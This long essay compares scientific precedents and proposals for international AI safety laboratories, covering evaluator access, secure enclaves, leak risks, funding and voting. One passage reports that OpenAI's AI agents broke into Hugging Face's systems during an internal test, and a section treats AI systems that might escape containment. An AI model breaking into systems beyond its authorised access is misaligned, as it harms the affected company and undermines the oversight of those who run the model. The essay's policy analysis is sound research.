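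The space station is a better example of rivals who depend on each other. The United States brought Russia into the project in 1993, and the two countries designed the station so that neither could easily run it alone. The Russian part provides most of the thrust that keeps it in orbit, and the American part provides most of the electricity. Between 2011, when the American shuttle retired, and 2020, astronauts could reach the station only in Russian spacecraft. The partnership survived Russia's annexation of Crimea and its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. CERN's council could suspend Russia in 2022 with tolerable losses to physics, but the station's partners could not do the same.

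The International Space Station partners also worked together without giving away their secrets. Under the 1998 agreement, each partner keeps legal control over the modules it supplies and over its own astronauts. It has to share the technical data the others need to do their part, but it can mark sensitive data to restrict how they use it. A similar arrangement could suit AI researchers from rival countries, who might agree on how to run a test and report the result without showing each other the model.

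This mutual dependence does not exist in AI. American export controls aim to weaken China's AI industry, and China has responded by trying to reduce its reliance on American chips. If one country left a joint AI laboratory, its own models would keep working. China was never part of the International Space Station. In 2011 the US Congress barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China without special permission, and China built its own station, which has had a permanent crew since 2022. US cooperation in space lasted with Russia, where the two countries' hardware was interdependent, but hardly began with China.

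### The Human Genome Project and its private competitor

The Human Genome Project resembles AI more than the others do, because a company tried to finish before the public project did. Public laboratories, mainly in the United States and Britain, began reading the full sequence of human DNA in 1990. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* calls it a top-down project with a narrow goal set by the government, and notes that some biologists feared it would stifle curiosity in their field. In 1996 the leading laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to publish new stretches of sequence openly, if possible within 24 hours and well before writing a paper about them.

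Two years later the biologist Craig Venter launched Celera, a company that planned to sequence the human genome within three years, at about a tenth of the public project's budget, and to charge for access to its database. The public laboratories sped up, and the two sides announced rough drafts together at the White House in June 2000. The public version stayed free to use.

Only some of the conditions that made rapid sharing work apply to AI safety. The public laboratories produced their own data, so they could decide to publish it, but much of the data that AI safety researchers want belongs to companies. Publishing a DNA sequence also did little obvious harm, whereas a detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards could help people who want to misuse the model. A joint laboratory could often publish its test methods within a day, but it would have to withhold some findings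 until developers had fixed the problem.

The public project kept up with Celera because it had a far larger budget and could buy the same sequencing machines, which Celera's parent company sold to anyone. In AI, the companies have more money, so a joint laboratory could buy the same chips but far fewer of them. It would have a chance of competing on narrow problems, such as developing a standard test for a particular danger, where a few hundred good researchers matter more than the largest data centre.

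### The Super Collider as a national failure

Frazier uses American particle physics to argue that a national laboratory is the wrong kind of institution. In the early 1980s, plans for a large new accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York met opposition in Congress. The *New York Times* thought it would cost too much and take too long to keep up with CERN, and advised the country to take a bigger part in CERN instead. In 1992, the House of Representatives voted to stop funding the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, which Frazier prices at $5 billion. According to Frazier, CERN was planning a similar collider for nearly one-eighth of the cost.

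The Senate rescued the project that year, but in 1993 the House voted against it again and this time won. By then the expected cost had passed $10 billion. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* recounts that prominent researchers in condensed matter, the branch of physics behind electronics, had told Congress that the collider would take money from their own more useful work. The post says their testimony killed the project, but that probably overstates their influence, given what was happening to the budget.

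The comparison with CERN is less fair than it looks, because CERN could put its new collider in a tunnel it had already dug for an older one. The Super Collider in Texas needed a new tunnel more than three times as long, for a machine of nearly three times the energy. The United States also had success with particle physics at a national laboratory. Fermilab, a government laboratory near Chicago, ran the world's most powerful collider from the mid-1980s until 2009 and discovered the top quark there in 1995. The Super Collider therefore shows that Congress can abandon an expensive project halfway, but it is weaker evidence about whether one country can do the science.

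An international agreement might make it harder for a country to abandon a project. In June 1993 the US House voted to keep the space station by a margin of one, and in the same week it voted by a wide margin to end the Super Collider. The station already had partners in Europe, Canada and Japan, while the collider's backers had hoped for foreign money that mostly never came. But having partners does not guarantee funding. In December 2007, two months after the ITER treaty came into force, Congress cut the American payment for 2008 to a small fraction of what had been planned.

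The collider was cancelled for reasons that only partly apply to AI. Legislators who doubted the value of finding new particles would more easily see the value of testing AI models for dangerous abilities. But other AI researchers would compete for the same public money, as the condensed matter physicists did, and a laboratory that depends on yearly votes could lose its funding whenever the government changed.

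### The law behind the laboratories

All the lasting international organisations here relied on law. CERN and ITER are based on treaties, and the space station on an intergovernmental agreement. Governments also had to make further rules for the organisations to operate. CERN (2017) lists a headquarters agreement with Switzerland in 1955 and a separate agreement with France in 1965, when the laboratory spread across the border. A joint AI laboratory would need similar arrangements on immunities, staff and equipment, and probably exemptions from export controls on chips.

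Unlike the other projects, the Human Genome Project had no founding treaty. Funding agencies and laboratories coordinated their work, and the funders could make data sharing a condition of their grants. A similar arrangement may be the quickest way to start joint research on AI safety. But the original worked because the participants depended on the funders' money, and frontier developers do not.

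An international project can also be subject to regulation. The ITER treaty requires the organisation to follow French law on nuclear safety. In January 2022 France's nuclear regulator refused to let ITER start joining the sections of the reactor vessel until it had answered questions about radiation shielding and the weight of the building. A laboratory that trained or tested dangerous AI models might need the same kind of outside check, even if all its members trusted its scientists.

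The genome researchers saw early on that their results would raise questions that science could not settle. The American part of the project set aside up to 5 percent of its budget to study the ethical, legal and social effects of the work, including the danger that employers and insurers would use genetic tests against people. This research helped to identify the problem, but the protection came from a law that Congress passed in 2008, five years after the sequence was finished, which banned such discrimination in health insurance and employment.

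## How would an international laboratory for AI safety research work?

Of the four international bodies that Ho and colleagues outlined in 2023, only the AI Safety Project, modelled on CERN and ITER, is devoted to technical safety research. It would have large amounts of compute, its own engineers, and access to advanced models through agreements with the leading developers. It would recruit top experts in AI, AI safety and related fields, including people who would not otherwise work on safety but might join for the equipment and prestige.

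These researchers would look for dangerous behaviour and ways to train it out. They would also work out how to run a model safely once people are using it, including security, monitoring and responding to accidents. The Project would publish its safety findings. Member states could jointly own any other commercially valuable inventions, or license them cheaply, which would give governments another reason to join.

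Perceptions of AI risk vary around the world, so Ho and colleagues expect the countries and groups already worried about it to join first. They name the American and British governments, the companies that build frontier models, and civil society groups. Membership should widen later so that developers everywhere recognise the research and use it. Unlike CERN, the Project would not have to be an organisation of governments.

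The sketch gives no figures for staff, compute or budget. On governance, Ho and his co-authors call only for exceptional leaders and structures that keep the work on the critical questions. They are also unsure that such a project would be the best way to do safety research, since it might not get the models or the people it needs.

### Stanford's institute

Researchers at Stanford had already worked out many of the missing administrative details, though for a different kind of laboratory. In May 2022, *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, by Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, proposed a Multilateral AI Research Institute, an idea that came from a US national commission on AI. The institute would be based at an American research university, which already has buildings, administrators and experts in many subjects, because starting from nothing could take years. It would run a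 laboratory for basic and applied AI research and governance research, and host conferences, fellowships and short research visits.

They compared three legal forms that the United States already uses:

| Legal form | How it works | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative agreement | The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds a university or nonprofit and oversees the work | Quick to set up, and foreign partners can join easily | Small sums: the NSF's national AI institutes get up to $4 million a year each |
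| Federally funded research centre | The government owns the centre and pays a university or company to run it | Large, stable funding: one accelerator laboratory at Stanford received $1.73 billion over five years | Slow to set up, and the US government is always the main client |
| Joint endowment | Two governments pay into a fund and spend the interest | Cheap to administer | Costs can outgrow the fund: one US-Israeli endowment has not grown since 1984 |

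One recommendation is to start the institute under a cooperative agreement and perhaps turn it into a federal centre once it is established. That is sensible if speed matters most. But the usual grant of $4 million a year would hardly pay for a small team and its computers, so a safety laboratory that started this way would need many times that amount.

The founding agreement is the most useful part of the plan for a safety laboratory. Member governments would settle the rules on intellectual property, privacy, data sharing and security at the start, so that new projects could begin without renegotiating them. A governing body of member states would set broad priorities, but an independent academic committee would choose the projects. Governments could therefore ask for more work on cyberattacks, for example, but could not stop a study that might embarrass them.

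In other ways the institute is a poor match. Zhang and colleagues wanted to strengthen American leadership and show that AI can serve democratic values, so they would admit only "like-minded" countries. They mention nine likely partners, all American allies or close friends, such as Japan, France and Australia. Companies are optional partners, and the plan includes no arrangement for getting their models. The plan came out six months before ChatGPT, when this gap was less obvious.

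### Brundage's missing plan

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and one of Ho's co-authors, has proposed a much bigger project. His *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, from the end of 2024, describes a "CERN for AI" in which companies and countries would pool their resources and eventually build the most advanced AI together. Safety research is the second of its four steps, after designing and building highly secure chips and data centres to stop thieves from taking the pooled resources.

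In the second step, companies would let competitors' experts attack their models to find weaknesses, which companies rarely allow now. Outside scientists would study the inner workings of the newest models through special interfaces or on site. The partners would use AI systems to do safety research on a large scale and would merge their safety policies into one. They would also ask the public how much risk is acceptable. The laboratory could do all of this without taking the third step, which is to build a frontier model.

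Brundage now thinks the biggest obstacle to the idea is that nobody has written a detailed plan that addresses doubts about feasibility and shows companies and governments what they would gain. When a student asked him after the lecture why the idea was controversial, he answered that it could go against some parties' interests, but he later decided that this was the wrong answer.

Stanford's plan was fairly detailed about the site, legal form and funding, yet a year later Ho and colleagues still described the institute as exploratory. None of the three proposals settles the details that would matter most to a developer: what it has to hand over, who will see that material, and what it gets in return.

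Brundage suggests that companies begin by raising their commitments in turn. One company might commit 1 percent of its compute, a second would match it, the first would go up to 3 percent, and so on, so that nobody takes a big risk at once. Companies could also sign a contract that binds them only once enough others have signed. Either method would work for both model access and compute. The companies would probably need special permission from governments, because competition law has no exception for safety.

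| | AI Safety Project | Stanford's institute | Brundage's first two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Technical safety research | AI research and governance, guided by democratic values | Secure data centres, then shared safety research |
| Founders | American and British governments, developers, civil society | The United States, then its allies | A few companies and countries, ideally led by the United States |
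| Legal form | Open | Cooperative agreement at first | Open |
| Source of models | Agreements with developers | No specific arrangement | The member companies |

### Which research needs the weights?

Ho and colleagues (2023) divided safety research into work that needs only queries to a model and work that needs its weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) offers a finer division.

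| Access | What the researcher can do | Research this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send queries and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning or with its safety filters off | Tests for dangerous abilities and for ways around the safeguards |
| Grey-box | Also see how likely the model was to choose each word, see some of its internal activity, and retrain it on new data | Better estimates of how often a model misbehaves, and of the worst it could do after someone modified it |
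| White-box | See and change all of the model's internal activity, and retrain it towards any goal | Interpretability, the study of how a model works inside; finding behaviour that queries miss |

Queries alone can miss rare dangerous answers. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A researcher who asks 1,000 times has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. With grey-box access, she can calculate the chance of that answer from the probabilities the model assigns to its words.

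White-box research requires access to a model's weights, but researchers don't need their own copy. Charnock and colleagues explain that researchers can use some white-box tools through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or they can work at the developer's offices. An international laboratory could therefore keep copies of older models and publicly downloadable ones, and study the newest models remotely or at the developers' offices.

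Researchers also need time and information. Outside testers had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. In a week, testers can use existing tools to find obvious weaknesses, but they rarely have time to design a new test or rerun one that failed.

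A laboratory that received only finished models would miss some of the most serious failures, even with a month to test each model. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates models for a living and would benefit from wider access, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

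### If developers refuse access

A safety laboratory cannot do much of this unless developers agree to it. By late 2026, some had agreed to more than Ho and his co-authors could have counted on in 2023. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, was getting access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture.

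Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. Days before these terms, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a lot of control over what outside reviewers could publish.

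OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed them but concluded in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

An international laboratory could copy the METR arrangement by sending its staff to the companies, which would be easier than persuading the companies to send their models to the laboratory. Its contracts could also vary the level of access by release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, grey-box access for a big improvement, and white-box access for a model far more capable than its predecessors.

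But the companies chose these evaluators, and may be less willing to give desks and laptops to people who work for a group of foreign governments. Brundage thinks companies might take part in a joint project partly to avoid being nationalised or regulated out of existence. If so, a voluntary laboratory would depend for some of its access on the threat of laws that its supporters hope to avoid or postpone.

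### If the weights leak

A researcher with enough access could copy a model's weights, train an imitation on its answers, or work out how the developer built the model. The remedies in the 2023 paper are to restrict membership, give each researcher only part of the information, control access to the models and review the work internally. Restricting membership conflicts with the plan to admit more countries later. A government that worries about theft will worry more with every new member, so the laboratory could grow only if its security did not depend on trusting everyone inside.

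Secure enclaves may provide that kind of security. An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. A test inside one works like this:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret keys into each chip and publishes certificates, so that anyone can check that a signature comes from a genuine chip.
2. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software in the enclave. The developer and the tester each compare it with the fingerprint of the software they agreed on.
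3. If the fingerprints match, the developer uploads the weights and the tester uploads the questions, both over encrypted connections.
4. The enclave runs the code that both sides approved, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

The method also hides the tester's questions from the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that most proposals for outside access protect only the company's secrets. If a developer sees the questions, it may train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make the test worthless.

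The UK's AI safety institute and Anthropic did a trial run of the method in 2024. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, report that the test itself took under two hours, but it used GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology questions, so neither side had secrets to protect.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., November 2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in which both sides had real secrets. The questions, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, came from the unused reserve of a private benchmark. AVERI, the evaluation institute where Brundage now works, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private questions. The encryption slows the computer by less than 5 percent.

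This is real progress, but AVERI still had to trust Google a good deal. Google owned the model, supplied the computer through its cloud business, and ran the service that signed and checked the report on the enclave's software. Some of the code that ran the model was also secret, and AVERI agreed to proceed without being able to inspect all of it. An international laboratory could solve part of this problem by running enclaves in its own data centre.

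Model size is another limit. Flash Lite ran on a single chip, but the largest models would need many protected chips working together, which Trask and colleagues plan to try next. They found that legal agreements and code reviews now delay such tests more than computing does. A permanent laboratory with standard contracts could help reduce these delays.

Enclaves work well when both sides can agree in advance on what code will run and what output may leave. Interpretability researchers often look at one result before deciding what to examine next, so asking for approval at every step would slow them badly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that an enclave could in principle protect a model during both training and everyday use, but that the technology makes it harder for engineers to train and debug models. For exploratory work, sending researchers to the developer's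 offices is probably still better.

### If the findings help attackers

Some safety findings, such as a list of ways around a model's safeguards, are dual-use, meaning they can serve peaceful or harmful ends. Charnock and colleagues suggest redacting details that the main result does not depend on and sending the most hazardous reports only to people with strong security.

Stanford's institute would do mostly unclassified work. Its planners saw this as a limitation but also as an advantage, because foreign researchers could join without American security clearances. A safety laboratory would need to do both open and classified work. Most of its staff could work openly on test methods and training techniques, while a small, vetted group handled work on weapons and publicly reported only its conclusions. Members would then have to agree on who does the vetting, and a country whose scientists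 repeatedly failed it might question why it should help fund the laboratory.

Enclaves also help here, because the questions in a weapons test can themselves be dangerous. A government could test a company's model with questions based on secret knowledge of biological weapons without showing those questions to the company or the other members.

### If researchers leave the companies

A laboratory that hired the best safety researchers could make frontier models less safe, because those researchers would no longer be at the companies to influence how the models are trained. Ho and colleagues think safety research may work best close to development, where researchers understand the systems and can influence them. They propose that company researchers take joint appointments or advisory roles at the laboratory.

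Joint appointments, in which a researcher works for both an AI company and the laboratory, would suit developing new methods but not testing models. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, and many company researchers own shares in their employer. A researcher with a joint appointment could design an interpretability tool at the laboratory but should not judge whether their employer's next model is safe.

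The laboratory could avoid that conflict by hosting company researchers for a few months at a time, as Stanford's institute would host visitors, or by having its own staff work inside the companies, as METR does. It could also train people who have never worked for a developer, though that would be slow.

### Who pays and who decides?

Suppose three states with national incomes of $10 trillion, $3 trillion and $1 trillion share a yearly budget of $1 billion in proportion to income, as CERN's members roughly do. The largest state would pay about 71% of the budget.

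| State | National income | Share of the budget | Yearly payment | Votes | Payment if the largest state leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 trillion | 71.4% | $714 million | 1 | None |
| B | $3 trillion | 21.4% | $214 million | 1 | $750 million |
| C | $1 trillion | 7.1% | $71 million | 1 | $250 million |

Each state pays about 7 cents for every $1,000 of its income, which seems fair, but the voting may seem less fair to A. Each state has one vote and decisions need a simple majority, so B and C can outvote A although they pay only $286 million between them. They could raise the budget by $100 million, and A would have to pay $71 million of the increase. They could also admit a new member that A regards as a rival.

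If A left, B and C would have to pay three and a half times as much or run the laboratory on less than a third of its budget. A therefore has more influence than its single vote suggests, but it can use that influence only by threatening to wreck the laboratory by leaving.

Giving votes in proportion to payments would be worse. A would have 71 percent of the votes and could decide everything, so B and C would be subsidising A's national laboratory. A compromise is to require important decisions to win the support of a majority of states and of states that together pay more than half the budget. A could then block any proposal, but would need B or C to pass one. Giving each member one vote works at CERN partly because no member pays close to 71 percent of the budget. If a second state with an income of $10 trillion joined this laboratory, A's payment would fall to about $417 million.

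Zhang and colleagues also want contributions to reflect each country's resources, and would accept hardware, data and staff as well as money. They suggest that the United States choose the first chair, since it would pay the start-up costs, but they propose no voting rule. Brundage worries that a country or company with a secret AI project could use its vote to slow the others down, and suggests choosing some decision-makers at random. In a laboratory that only did safety research, members would be more likely to abuse their votes by denying the laboratory access to their own companies' models.

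### What could it add now?

Ho et al. hoped in 2023 that the Project would speed up safety research by giving it more people, money and compute. That case is weaker now because developers run large safety teams of their own and have begun to use AI systems for the research. In August 2026 Anthropic published a paper called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Alignment failures are cases where a model does not act as its developers intended. If the title's claim holds widely, the companies with the most compute can also do the most safety research, and a few hundred extra scientists would make less difference than they would have in 2023.

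Somebody still has to check the results, and there will be more to check as automated research gets cheaper. A company has an interest in believing that it has fixed its model, and an AI system that helped with the repair may have the same blind spots as the model it repaired. A joint laboratory could repeat the work with tests that the company and its AI systems had never seen. It could also test whether a method that worked on one company's models works on another's.

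Companies would find it hard to make such comparisons because developers do not usually give competitors special access to their models. But Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The laboratory might need a separate team for each developer, all using the same tests.

The laboratory would also be more independent than some current evaluators. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or about $200 million a year. A laboratory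 with the budget in the example would have five times as much per year as either company plans to invest, and none of it would come from the companies whose models it tests.

Finally, the laboratory could keep old models. Developers retire models when better ones arrive, and other researchers can repeat an experiment only if the model is still available. A retired model's weights are worth less to a thief than the newest ones, so a developer might agree to deposit a copy. Interpretability researchers from every member state could then study models that had recently been at the frontier, without waiting for a company to give them access.

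## Could countries build advanced AI together instead of regulating private developers?

A laboratory that only does safety research depends on AI companies for access to the models they train. Some people propose ending that dependence by having governments train frontier models themselves. Most of these proposals aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful work as well as people can.

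Brundage notes that a joint international project could take over the development of advanced AI or run alongside the existing industry. To take over, it would need a law that stops everyone else from building the same thing. It could run alongside the industry without such a law, but it would not restrain its competitors.

### The Baruch Plan

The idea that governments should jointly own a dangerous technology goes back to 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. A State Department committee asked a panel of consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how to prevent a nuclear arms race. The panel concluded that inspections alone would fail if countries could mine and enrich uranium for power stations, because inspectors would have to work out what each plant was really for. It proposed that an international authority own every uranium mine and every dangerous plant.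 Any mine owned by someone else would then be a violation, and inspectors would only have to find it. The panel also wanted the authority to do its own research, because good scientists would not want to spend their careers only policing others.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June 1946. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear activities, and license and inspect the rest. Once the system worked, the United States would stop making bombs and give up the ones it had. Baruch added that punishment for violators should be certain, and that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape it.

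The Soviet Union instead wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs before discussing controls. It was secretly building its own bomb, and Baruch's plan would have opened its territory to inspectors while the Americans kept their weapons. The veto was also its main protection in the UN, where the United States could count on most of the votes. The Americans weakened their case by testing two bombs in the Pacific during the talks. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

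In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe looked for lessons from this episode. They found that radical plans can win broad support when a technology seems to threaten everyone's existence, but that the support may be shallow or cynical. Secrecy probably did harm. The public can push governments to cooperate, but it is often poorly informed and easy to manipulate. Scientists can have a lot of influence if they understand politics. Zaidi and Dafoe also found that governments mostly improvised, with little sign of a grand strategy.

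The disagreement over who should go first would probably return with AI. Countries that are behind will not accept controls that preserve the leader's advantage, which the leader will not give up until it trusts the controls. The campaign for a *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* lists the Baruch Plan among its models, along with ITER and CERN, although it is the only one of the three that governments never carried out.

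### MAGIC

The closest modern equivalent is the *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a 2023 proposal from Conjecture, a London AI company. Conjecture argues that a model might become dangerous during training, so testing the finished model would be too late, and someone has to monitor each training run and be able to stop it. It concludes that a single facility should develop all advanced AI, with a moratorium on such work elsewhere. Member states would jointly fund the facility and share the benefits. Developers outside it could still build narrow AI, which does one kind of task.

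MAGIC could not work without national laws. Every country with enough chips for the forbidden training runs would need a statute defining those runs, an agency to detect them and penalties for violators. Ordinary regulation sets rules for how developers can build frontier models safely, whereas MAGIC would stop them from building such models at all. The proposal expressly leaves aside the legislation needed to enforce the ban and whether countries could ever agree to it.

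It is also unclear why monitoring training runs requires a single facility, since inspectors could work in five licensed data centres and have the power to stop a run in any of them. The better argument for a single facility is that five licensed companies would still be competing, and each would want its inspectors to hurry.

### A laboratory built like a virus laboratory

In *A Joint International AI Lab*, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) assume that countries have already chosen to coordinate closely on AI. Writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, they compare a shared laboratory with an "AGI Manhattan Project" run by one country. Their main precedent for the shared laboratory's governance and working rules is the Biosafety Level 4 laboratory, where scientists in sealed suits handle viruses such as Ebola. They also discuss how to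 protect secret technical settings, prevent leaks, and respond if the work reveals a threat to global security.

The comparison makes sense for an AI system that might escape or be stolen. A virus laboratory relies on several barriers so that one mistake does not release a virus, and an AI laboratory could do the same with isolated computers, vetted staff and strict limits on what leaves the building. Containment can still fail for ordinary reasons. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a high-security site at Pirbright in England, probably through damaged drains.

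More importantly, a dangerous virus never needs to leave the laboratory, but most people can benefit from an AI model only if they can use it. The member governments would therefore face constant pressure to release the models they had paid for. Virus laboratories are also subject to national biosafety rules, so they are a precedent for a laboratory that regulators supervise.

### Intelsat for AGI

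Forethought, a research nonprofit in Oxford, prefers a commercial precedent. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation, built the first global network of communications satellites. In 1960 the American telephone company AT&T was planning its own network, which would probably have served mainly rich countries. The US government wanted one that also reached the developing world, partly to score a victory over the Soviet Union. In 1962 Congress passed a law creating a private company, COMSAT, to work with other countries on the network. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the agreements that founded Intelsat, with COMSAT as its manager. By 1969 Intelsat's satellites covered every inhabited continent.

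Each country's share of the votes depended on how much it was expected to use the network. The United States began with 60.1 percent and could never fall below 50.5 percent, so nothing could pass without it. On fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed countries holding another 12.5 percent to agree. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so some Europeans had to vote in favour. For some of these decisions, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days of deadlock, so the Europeans could only delay them.

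The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40 percent. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade but later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables. Its members privatised it in 2001.

Unlike the 2025 report, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively claims that a joint AGI project is a good idea, and it sets out a detailed plan. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would ban anyone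 else from training a model with more than 10^27 computing operations without the organisation's approval. That is roughly fifty times what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4 in 2023.

Non-member countries that respected the limit would get cheap access to the organisation's models and a share of the profits. Countries that broke it would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

The United States would own 52 percent of the organisation, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that respected the limit, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. Votes would be proportional to ownership. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two thirds of the votes.

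Companies' shares would carry no votes, which could weaken the limit on American power. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and only the other 77 percent carried votes, the American share of the vote would be 52/77, or 67.5 percent, just over two thirds. The main proposal also requires two thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions, so the Americans would need five of the other eight. The draft treaty in its appendix omits this safeguard.

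Like MAGIC, this plan requires every member country to have laws against private frontier development, though it would cover fewer countries and allow exceptions. Keeping competitors out was easier for Intelsat because the US government controlled all American launch rockets, whereas private companies now own almost all advanced AI chips.

### Europe's CERN for AI and an Airbus for AI

Other designs would let private developers carry on. The most detailed is *CERN for AI* (2024), from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. In it, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues argue that Europe cannot rely on foreign companies or on regulation alone to make AI trustworthy. They want a European institution to treat making AI trustworthy as a scientific problem, while also strengthening Europe's economy and security.

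They estimate that it would cost €31.5 billion over three years:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 200,000 "superchips", each containing two AI chips | €13 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and other physical infrastructure | €6.5 billion |
| Connections between the chips | €5 billion |
| 3,000 staff, at an average of €500,000 a year each | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Other operations | €1 billion |

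The chips would be housed in at most five places, because training a large model over widely scattered computers is inefficient. Juijn and colleagues want the institution to run between three and ten research programmes on neglected approaches rather than have Europe copy the American companies, which have better equipment and years of experience. One programme might build systems with a mathematical proof that they will stay within set limits, and another might study the inner workings of existing models. The institution could still train large general-purpose models to earn money and gain experience.

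*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) adds a plan for governing the institution. The first members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, plus trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Their representatives would have ultimate control. Two boards of independent experts would check whether the work served the mission and advise on scaling up and releasing models. Programme directors would have broad freedom to choose projects. The institution would be a Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private body that the EU can create under its founding treaties.

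Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) calls for a similar laboratory "for the rest of the world", outside the United States and China. It mentions Europe, Canada, Japan, Australia, Singapore and South Korea, all of which spend public money on national AI projects with little coordination. Governments and companies would build frontier models together and make them widely available, much as European governments created Airbus to compete with Boeing.

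Airbus is an encouraging example of a joint industrial project, but its success came slowly. Its first airliner entered service in 1974, and it did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing in a year until 2003. Its success is also a weak argument for choosing a joint developer over regulation. Airbus gave airlines another supplier, but regulators make flying safer by refusing to certify unsafe aircraft, whether Airbus or Boeing built them.

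| Design | Members | Who decides | Private frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | States that join the moratorium | Member states together | Illegal |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders; others can buy shares | The United States on most questions; two-thirds majorities on major ones | Illegal in member countries above a compute limit, unless approved |
| European CERN for AI | EU and EEA countries, with partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada | Representatives of member countries | Unrestrained |
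| Airbus for AI | Countries outside the United States and China, with companies | Governments and companies in partnership | Unrestrained |

### Could a public developer keep up?

Juijn and colleagues thought 200,000 superchips would make Europe competitive with the leading companies by 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest a combined $725 billion or so that year. The European budget comes to €10.5 billion a year for three years, or about $12 billion a year at $1.15 to the euro. The four companies together would spend about sixty times as much in 2026.

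This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the companies spend much of their money on running AI for customers and on other cloud services. A laboratory without hundreds of millions of users would not need most of that. But the four companies would still spend an average of fifteen times as much each as the laboratory. Forethought, whose plan is for a joint project to outspend everyone else, expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if the trend in computing power continues. It doubts that governments would easily put so much into one project.

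Petropoulos and colleagues reply that the richest developer will not necessarily win. They point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that caught up quickly with relatively few resources, and to new training methods that rely less on copying huge amounts of human data. This argument has some merit, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2024 case for the same institution, in which Juijn and colleagues argued that almost any promising approach would need a lot of compute and that a small investment might produce models nobody used. If scale matters that much, €31.5 billion is probably too little, but if good ideas matter more, a cheaper laboratory might be enough.

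The most plausible version would have enough compute to try new methods on fairly large models, without trying to match the best ones. It could be useful, but it would earn less from selling its models. That is a problem for the funding plan, because €10.5 billion a year is about three quarters of what the EU spends on Horizon Europe, its main research programme. Juijn and colleagues consider joint borrowing by member states, but say the institution would then have to pay for itself. They also suggest private investment, but warn that some partners might sacrifice trustworthiness for speed. A public developer with debts or impatient investors would face some of the same pressure as a private one to release models early.

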